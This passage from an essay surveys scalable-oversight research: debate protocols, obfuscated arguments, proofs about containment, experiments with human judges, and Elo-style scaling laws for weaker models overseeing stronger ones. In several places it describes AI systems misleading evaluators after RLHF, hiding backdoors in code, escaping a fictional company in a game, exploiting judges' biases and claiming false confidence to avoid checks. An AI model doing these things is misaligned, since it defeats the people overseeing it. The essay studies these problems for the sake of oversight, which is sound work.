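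The dispute could have ended at any of 64 numbers, and the judge has tested only one. That is enough because a wrong total always has at least one wrong half, so an honest Bob can always find a half to dispute and follow the error down to a single number. If Alice had said 18 and told the truth throughout, every half would have been right and Bob could not have won. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of a trillion takes 40 rounds.

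*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge has to read. In its version of debate, Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of s steps, this comes to log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

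Debates can also be about code. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value, and the first AI defends it. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

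If the theory applied fully in practice, there would be little reason to enhance the judge. The debaters would do the difficult work, and the judge would only have to do things ordinary people can do, such as add two numbers, follow a pointer and settle one small factual claim.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and say that debate depends on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The judge also needs some access to the facts. Two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody sees the coin. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. Rewarding each AI for beating the other should encourage honesty, but only if an honest debater can refute the other's lies.

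### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a weaker checker can't always verify an argument. In the practice debates they arranged between people, mostly on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses the number RSA-2048. A computer can quickly show, without finding any factors, that it is not prime, so both debaters know it has prime factors. Alice claims it has none. She chooses a number X and divides her claim in two: no prime factor is below X, and none is above X. Bob knows at least one half is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could reliably tell, he could factor the number. The difficulty of factoring, which made factors such good evidence, therefore keeps him from identifying the false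 half.

Bob can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. Spot checks do not help the judge much either, because almost every step of the dishonest argument is correct. If one step in a million is false, checking a thousand at random will find it about once in a thousand attempts.

Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably see through this trick, because finding factors is so obviously hard, but they found no way to see through the physics arguments. To build such an argument, they say, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way, and then for the claims that support it. Eventually the debater is either defending a true claim or has collected enough plausible false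 ones to support a wrong answer.

This is consistent with the PSPACE theorem, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A Bob with unlimited power would factor the number. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

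An enhanced judge would be no better than Bob at saying where the factors of RSA-2048 lie, but she might need less of an argument spelled out. Experts have concepts that let them argue compactly, and Barnes and Christiano point out that the same argument becomes much longer when every step has to make sense to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the version people can judge may be too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short. A judge who shared more of the AI's concepts could work with a shorter argument, which would have fewer places to hide a flaw. Ordinary expert training gives some of the same advantage.

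### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) was one of the first attempts to make debate work for realistic debaters. Under its rules, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. But this still takes a lot of work, because the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge.

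Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by no longer asking Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one claim to pursue, and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

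Alice scores points if Bob's estimates are inconsistent between rounds or the judge rules them wrong at the end, but only if she predicted the direction of his error.

Suppose Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One range does, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a range at random and says Bob's estimate for it is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. To do better she would have to know where the factor is, so she no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

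An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the right answers to the smaller claims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when the chance of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small. A conclusion supported by many separate studies can be stable, but a mathematical proof usually isn't, because one false step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to a proof checker, a small program such as Lean that mechanically confirms every step of a formal proof.

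Without stability, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but also some true ones. An overseer using this method would reject many lies and would also turn down some good proposals.

The guarantee has other weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy another way. An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, which came from the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

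### Conclusions with evidence to spare

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the guarantee so that it holds for every question. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that claim.

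Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error, and if he checks 16, he will find at least one about 99% of the time. But if Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can reject the argument as too sensitive.

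The chance of catching a lie falls with each further level of the debate. If each of five levels cuts that chance to a quarter of what it was, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching Alice, and about 4,700 debates are enough to catch her 99% of the time. That is far fewer than the number of claims at the bottom of the complete tree, which is about 9.5 billion if every claim splits into 99 others.

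Li and colleagues also proved that no method which treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on the same tree. This gives a rough idea of how much an enhanced judge would help. If she could settle claims one level further up, the debate would have four levels instead of five and would need about a quarter as many repetitions. This would help, but it would not be enough to check an argument that depends on every one of thousands of steps, unless she could take in most of the argument at once.

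Chen and colleagues reached a similar limit without using debate. They showed that a single AI can prove its result to a judge if the result would still hold with a small proportion of the human judgements wrong. The number of judgements to check is roughly inversely proportional to the share of errors the result can survive, so a result that survives errors in 1% of them requires on the order of a hundred checks. They also cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation that relies on a black box, because the judge has to check every answer from the black box if the result depends on all of them.

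A weak overseer can therefore verify conclusions that have more evidence than they need, and conclusions that a machine can check step by step. The difficult cases are long chains of human judgements in which a single mistake invalidates the conclusion.

### Proofs that control is impossible

Some researchers argue that no method of checking could be enough. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint of an article that appeared in a journal in 2021, base their argument on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide this correctly in every case. Their argument has four steps:

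1. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a second program, which runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T stops.
3. The second program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such checker.

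The proof concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program, but people who build an AI can choose which program to run. For example, they can put any program inside another that shuts it down after an hour. The combination will certainly stop, even though nobody has a general way to tell whether the inner program would stop if left alone. The proof also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". An overseer could refuse to run any program without a proof of safety, but would also reject some harmless ones.

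Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think this doesn't help with a superintelligence, which would be a general-purpose program taking the state of the world as its input. They may well be right that a proof about such a program would be extremely hard to find, but Turing's theorem doesn't show that it would be impossible.

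The busy beaver problem, one of their own examples, illustrates the difference. The problem is to find the most that a very simple program of a given size can write before it stops, and no method can solve it for every size. When they wrote, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with the help of a proof checker.

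Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes a more general version of the argument, which relies on Rice's theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Containment, Fox argues, also depends on how they compute it. For instance, a program might write a secret into its memory, where someone could read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties, so he considers the question open, though he suspects that containment will turn out to be undecidable anyway.

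If a problem is undecidable, enhancing the overseers won't help them solve it. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer can carry out any step-by-step method that a person could follow. Nobody can prove the thesis, but almost all computer scientists accept it. Fox argues that the thesis holds even for people with unlimited time and arbitrarily advanced machines, because physical systems seem to obey the same limit. A radically enhanced brain would still be a physical system, so it could not solve the halting problem either.

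The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for a different limit. He thinks that advanced AIs will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations. If a decision depends on a million factors, a complete explanation may be too long to follow, and a short one will leave something out. This argument supports premise 1, and enhancement could make a difference here because the limit depends on how much a mind can hold. The argument gives less support to premise 2, because interactive proofs and debates do not require the verifier to follow a complete explanation. The colour-blind man, for example, took part in his proof without finding out what red looks like.

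### Something to check against

A checker also needs a standard. The standard for a factorisation is obvious, but nobody has written one down for most of what people care about. Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that someone has found perfectly reliable rules for preventing harm and expressed them in a programming language. Fox regards producing such rules as a serious problem in its own right. People would have to agree on what they want from intelligent machines, then say it precisely enough for a machine to interpret. Even a rule against harming people leaves open whether an insult is a harm, and how likely a harm has to be before the machine must avoid it.

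Checking against the wrong standard can be disastrous. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Wiener's retelling of a story by W. W. Jacobs, in which a man uses a magic monkey's paw to wish for £200. He receives the money as compensation after his son is killed by machinery at his job. A proof checker would have found nothing wrong, because the man got the £200 he asked for.

Debate avoids part of this problem by relying on a person's judgement instead of a definition. The medicines regulator could decide whether a particular side effect is acceptable without defining "safe". But the theory treats her answers as correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems their protocol leaves unsolved. A stable argument can withstand scattered mistakes, but it may not withstand a bias that affects most of the judge's answers, and an AI rewarded for winning could learn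 to exploit such a bias. An enhanced judge might have fewer biases, or just different ones from the people she was judging for.

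## Experiments with people judging AI answers

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether people can tell right AI answers from wrong ones. These experiments are part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer could supervise a stronger AI, usually with help from other AI.

Researchers need to know the right answers to score the judges, so they can't run these experiments on questions that no human can answer. Instead, they usually choose questions that specialists can answer but the judges can't, such as points of evidence law for people with no legal training. This gap between laypeople and specialists stands in for the gap between people and a superintelligence, which would presumably be much wider.

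### The first experiments

Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions came from exams in many academic subjects, and others were about long texts that participants had little time to read. People who used the chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people working unaided. Participants said they had cross-examined it and asked it for specific facts, which suggested that people could get more out of an unreliable AI than it could produce alone.

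Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people judge debates between two AIs about a story that only the AIs could read. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. When a single AI argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, a more capable AI won more agreement whether the answer was right or wrong, so judges became less accurate.

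*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied models trained on human approval. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training made the models' answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks, although nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. This is the problem Christiano describes, in which training rewards whatever the overseer scores highly.

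### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the conversations that Bowman and colleagues had recorded. On the exam questions, participants took an average of 5.6 turns in conversations that ended in a wrong answer and 4.5 in those that ended in a right one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. If cross-examination had helped, longer conversations would be expected to lead to better answers, not worse ones. Length made no difference on the reading questions.

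Hard questions may lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest.

That rule can produce high scores. Suppose the medicines regulator takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. She knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, so alone she would score about 55. The AI is right 70% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the AI on the other 60, she can expect 40 + 42 = 82 points, more than her 55 or the AI's 70, but she hasn't caught any of the AI's 18 mistakes on the questions she didn't know.

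If a newer AI gets all of her 40 questions right and 58 of the others, her knowledge no longer adds anything. Together they score 98, the same as the AI alone, and she can't detect the two remaining mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by choosing subjects that participants would know very little about. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, discussed the question with the chatbot GPT-3.5 and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. They knew that the chatbot was right most of the time. When the researchers had asked it the same questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

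Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The assistant scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. The assistant had got one of each participant's questions wrong, and participants answered 72 of these 192 questions (38%) correctly. They went wrong on roughly 18% of the questions it had got right. They were about twice as likely to disagree with the assistant when it was wrong as when it was right, which shows some ability to tell its wrong answers from its right ones, though not much.

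In 20 of those 72 cases, the assistant had given the wrong answer beforehand but gave the right one during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work on a competent deceiver or on an AI whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

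Their other experiment gave people a better chance of getting the answers right. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on law, surgery and Lojban again. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 with an argument for it, then had about 20 minutes to research online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants scored 74%. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written for checking its answer, and that half scored 73%.

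Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have become surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The later participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer, showed the same pattern.

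Ten more people answered the questions by searching the web without any AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but seeing the AI's answer first may bring both good and bad researchers' scores closer to the AI's own. If so, an enhanced overseer could lose part of her advantage by reading the AI's conclusion before investigating the question herself.

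### Explanations and evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked more closely at what an AI should show the person checking. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot, using the majority view of three trained human fact-checkers as the right answer.

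The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI, judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among several people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

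Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows how often individuals were right on the 280 sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
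| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

The full explanation helped people a great deal when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Both the full explanation and a verdict with a confidence score caused over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong answers because the AI gave them. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because people still had to draw their own conclusions. This was the only kind of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy.

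Paying people extra for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance. Showing people two opposing explanations did reduce it, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people with no assistance. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored these explanations, which were twice as long as anything the other groups saw.

In a later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. People from the same pool had become better at fact-checking, and without assistance they judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly. Showing the AI's full output with its confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

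This approach works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to when it is wrong, and if people do better than the AI on some of the cases it finds difficult. With a superintelligence, there might be no such cases. A superintelligence working against its overseers could also claim to be confident about the answers it didn't want them to check.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, and people became more confident and less accurate. Rewarding accuracy helped, but people still said "I don't know" far less often than when they had no AI. This matters for oversight because an overseer who can't judge a proposal can refuse it or ask for more tests, but she has no reason to do so if she wrongly thinks she understands it.

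### Judging debates between AIs

The judges in Khan's experiment could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story, but an overseer of a superintelligence might have all the documents and still not understand them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to that situation. It tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. The debaters, two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, had much more knowledge than the judges but no text that was hidden from them.

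Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements. They became more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so here too hearing one side's explanation increased people's trust without improving their judgement.

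The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but some of it may only have brought judges back to the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the judges began below that level. Another limitation is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

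When the researchers combined judges' answers by a vote that gave more weight to the more confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. After a debate, judges who were at least 85% confident were right three times out of four, but they made up only 28% of the total. An overseer might therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the other cases for further checking.

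Debaters can also exploit the way people judge arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found, with 369 judges, that the way a debater presented its case shifted verdicts towards its side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

### When a person improves on the AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The pairs tended to do worse than the better partner when making decisions, and better when creating something, such as a text. They usually outperformed both partners if the person was better than the AI alone, but did worse than the AI if the AI was better. Overseeing a superintelligence would be a decision task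 in which the AI was much better, so it combines two conditions under which the pairs tended to do badly.

Part of the reason is that a person who reviews an AI's answers corrects some mistakes but also makes some right answers wrong. As the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a reviewer by how well she can tell right advice from wrong and how readily she accepts advice of any kind. When the AI is more accurate than she is, accepting its advice readily can improve her accuracy even if she is poor at telling right advice from wrong.

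Suppose a reviewer rejects half of an AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and every question has two options. If the AI is right 900 times in 1,000, she corrects 50 mistakes and spoils 45 right answers, which raises the score to 905. If the AI is right 990 times, she corrects 5 mistakes and spoils about 50 right answers, which lowers the score to about 945. To improve on that AI while still catching half of its mistakes, she would have to reject fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

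This supports the case for enhancement, since a reviewer would have to become much more discerning to remain useful. But it counts all mistakes as equally bad, which an overseer wouldn't do. The medicines regulator might gladly turn down 50 good drugs to stop 5 that would kill people. She would make fewer correct decisions than the AI and still prevent the worst outcomes. Most of these experiments measure whether people improve an AI's overall score, but for oversight it matters more how many serious mistakes they stop and how much they give up to do so.

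### Whether more able judges do better

If the case for enhanced overseers is right, more intelligent people should catch more of an AI's mistakes. The most direct test would give people of very different ability the same AI answers, on a subject new to all of them, and count how many mistakes each person caught. None of the experiments above was mainly designed to do this, but some provide indirect evidence.

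In their experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues also gave participants four short tests of numeracy and reasoning. Participants' accuracy correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with the ability to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so these two tests accounted for about 6% and 2% of the variation in accuracy. The other two tests, one of trick questions and one a spatial puzzle, showed no clear relationship with accuracy. None of the scores the researchers tried in fuller statistical models significantly predicted accuracy.

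These results suggest that somewhat cleverer people are not much better at judging AI answers. However, each participant answered only four questions, so luck strongly affected their scores and would have made any real relationship between cleverness and judging ability look weaker. All the participants were within the present human range, so the results are some evidence about modest enhancement but almost none about radical enhancement.

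*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared specialists judging AI-written research answers just outside their field with specialists judging answers within it. When an AI judge disagreed with them, those working just outside their field deferred to it significantly more often, while those within their field more often treated the disagreement as a matter of opinion. This shows that deeper knowledge makes people less deferential, but not that it makes them more accurate.

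In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, work experience in law or medicine had no detectable effect, though few participants had any. Practice seems to have mattered more. Participants in Jain's later round were almost seven percentage points more accurate on the difficult sentences than the earlier unassisted group. This difference was slightly larger than the improvement earlier participants had gained from seeing quotations. Many of the later participants had also practised on other fact-checking tasks, but the two groups contained different mixes of people, so practice may not account for all of the difference.

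An institution that wanted better judges could start by training them, which is much easier than giving them brain implants. A supporter of enhancement could reply that the distinction between knowledge and intelligence stops mattering when intelligence is high enough, because someone who could master contract law in an afternoon would soon have the specialist knowledge that these participants lacked.

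### AI assistance as an alternative to enhancement

AI tools can help an ordinary overseer search, check and argue, so they are a direct alternative to biological enhancement. They already exist, many people can use them at once, and developers can improve them along with the AI under review.

The gains so far are modest. Even when Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who had seen its quotations, accuracy reached only 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They also mention CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds faults in AI-written code. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

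Assistance also creates a problem, because the overseer has to know whether she can trust the assistant. Even an honest assistant can give poor help. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions GPT-4 wrote for Recchia's participants were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those who received these questions did slightly worse than those who didn't.

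An overseer who relies on an assistant's verdict has to trust its whole chain of reasoning. If the assistant supplies quotations instead, a program can confirm that they are genuine, as one did in Jain's experiment, and the overseer only has to trust the assistant's selection. A dishonest assistant could still choose genuine quotations that point to a false conclusion.

Researchers can test an AI assistant on thousands of questions with known answers and, once it passes, can make exact copies of it. They couldn't do this with an enhanced human. But the test results, like any track record, would be better evidence of competence than of honesty.

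An enhanced human would have the advantage of judgement that didn't come from the same training as the AI's. Combining people with AI worked in Jain's experiment because the two tended to make different mistakes. An ordinary person's judgement is also independent of the AI's training, but that helps little if she can't follow the question at all. Enhanced overseers would probably still use AI assistants, since they could not read everything a superintelligence produced. They would have to decide how far to trust those assistants, but might be better than ordinary people at noticing when one was misleading them.

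## Experiments with weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Neither enhanced humans nor superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can test how well one would oversee the other. But researchers can have a weaker AI model oversee a stronger one and count how often the overseer succeeds. Models are much cheaper to study than people. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from model judges. Researchers can also swap an overseer for a better one and keep everything else the same, which is the nearest anyone has come to an experiment on enhancement.

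These experiments can show how the chance of success changes with the gap between overseer and AI, but not where people would fall on the same scale.

### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had 14 language models play four games, in each of which an overseer faces AIs that try to get past it:

- In Debate, the overseer judges a debate between two AIs.
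- In Mafia, a group of overseers has to work out which player is secretly working against the rest.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer has to say whether an AI has hidden a malfunction in a program.
- In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates what happens.

They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opposing AI's rating is E_H, the overseer's chance of success is:

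p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and both depend on the game being played. Only the difference between the overseer's rating and its opponent's affects their chances of winning. Each model also has a general rating, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

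They expected general ability to affect skill at a game in three phases:

1. Below some threshold, a player is too weak to play at all, and a little more ability makes no difference. A toddler never wins at chess.
2. Above the threshold, each extra point of general rating adds a fixed number of points to the game rating. This number is the slope.
3. Above a second threshold, the player has mastered the game and further ability adds nothing. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

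A simple counting game with a known winning strategy produced roughly this curve. In the oversight games, the slopes differed considerably. Overseers with higher general ratings did better at Debate and Wargames, while their opponents gained almost nothing from being more capable. In Mafia both sides gained, but the overseers gained more. The opposing AIs gained more only in Backdoor Code. Extra ability helped the overseer more than the AI in three of the four games, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to enhance overseers.

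The estimated success rates are much less encouraging. The table gives them for an AI whose general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half the debates, so 51.7% is close to no oversight. These success rates are already for chains of overseers with whatever number of links works best, and they fall further for even stronger AIs.

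### What narrowing the gap would achieve

The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how much enhancement might help. Suppose enhancement raises an overseer's rating in some game by 200 points.

| Overseer's rating compared with the AI's | Chance of success | Chance after gaining 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| 800 behind | 1% | 3% |
| 600 behind | 3% | 9% |
| 400 behind | 9% | 24% |
| 200 behind | 24% | 50% |
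| Level | 50% | 76% |

An overseer who starts 400 points behind the AI succeeds about 9% of the time. Closing half of the gap raises that to 24%, and closing all of it raises it to 50%. Each 200-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 3.2, but an overseer who starts 800 points behind and gains 200 still succeeds only about 3% of the time. Enhancement therefore raises the chance of success much less when the gap is as large as people usually imagine for a superintelligence than when the overseer is already close to the AI.

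Even a 50% success rate would be poor if a single failure were irreversible. An overseer needs to be about 800 points ahead to succeed 99% of the time. By definition, a superintelligence is far ahead of its overseers in general ability, so they could lead by that much only in a task that strongly favoured them. Designing the task well could therefore matter more than improving the overseer.

The benefit of enhancement also depends on the slope. If each point of general ability adds only a quarter of a point in the game, 200 points of enhancement add 50 points there, and the chance of winning for an overseer who starts 400 points behind rises from 9% to 12%. An overseer in the first phase gains nothing until she crosses the threshold. Conitzer's ants are in this phase, because an ant somewhat cleverer than the others still can't judge an antifungal treatment. In the last phase, enhancement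 is unnecessary because the overseer already does the task as well as anyone could.

The formula also treats the AI's rating as fixed. If the overseer gains 200 points while developers improve the AI by 200, her chance of success doesn't change. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that as the model writing answers became more capable, the models checking them caught a smaller share of its wrong answers, partly because it made fewer superficial mistakes.

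### Chains of overseers

A wide gap in capability between overseer and AI could be split into several narrow ones. Stuart Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2008), a message to a mailing list, described a paper he had recently finished on this idea. (A wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum dates the paper to 2007.) People would check an AI only slightly more capable than themselves, which would check a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a "GodAI" that nobody could understand directly.

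Armstrong admitted that the idea of limited humans guiding such a machine "seems ridiculous". He answered that people are hopeless at predicting the consequences of a moral system but good at judging whether those consequences are acceptable, so the AI would make the predictions for people to judge. In the abstract for an Oxford seminar, he said that this reduces the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trusting it.

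An encyclopedia entry on LessWrong lists the chain's drawbacks. Each AI can improve on the one before only as much as its checker can follow. Supervising every level slows development, and the first AI has to be simple enough for people to understand. Armstrong expected the result to fall well short of the best possible future, because the chain would learn only from present human values.

Engels and colleagues worked out when a chain helps. Every link has to hold, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances for each link. Let G be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final AI, and let D be how far behind that AI the overseer starts in the game itself. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has n equal steps, the chance of success is:

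p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

The table applies this to three cases.

| Number of steps | G = 400, overseer starts 400 behind in the game | G = 400, overseer starts level in the game | G = 800, overseer starts 400 behind in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 33.3% |

When the overseer is 400 points behind and G is also 400, the game favours neither side. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed 5.8% of the time. Oversight with one step was unlikely to work, and adding a second step makes success even less likely.

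If an overseer has an even chance against an AI whose general rating is 400 points higher, the game favours overseers. An overseer with the same general rating as the AI would be 400 points ahead. Splitting the gap into two steps puts each overseer 200 points ahead. Each then succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 57.7% of the time. With four steps, each overseer succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Two steps are therefore better than either one or four.

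Chains help most in the case with a general gap of 800. The overseer again starts 400 points behind, but the game favours overseers by 400 points at equal ability, and four steps raise the chance of success from 9% to 33%. A chain exploits an advantage that overseers already have. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when the game favours neither side, and their calculations gave the same answer when it favours the AI.

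An enhanced human could also act as an intermediary between ordinary people and the AI. Suppose the game favours neither side, ordinary people are 400 points behind the AI, and she is halfway between them. She would succeed 24% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary people working alone, but this gain may disappear if people can't rely on what she tells them. By this arithmetic, she improves on direct oversight only if there is at least a 38% chance that she reports honestly or that people notice when she doesn't. Many people would put the chance higher than that for a fellow human, which is the best argument for using a human intermediary rather than an AI, though an AI that people trusted just as much would do equally well.

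The multiplication assumes that the links fail independently. In practice a mistake at an early link could make later ones more likely, especially if the links are similar models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research showing that a language model used as an evaluator recognises its own outputs and scores them higher than other models' outputs. An enhanced human would be less likely to share a fault with the AIs on either side of her.

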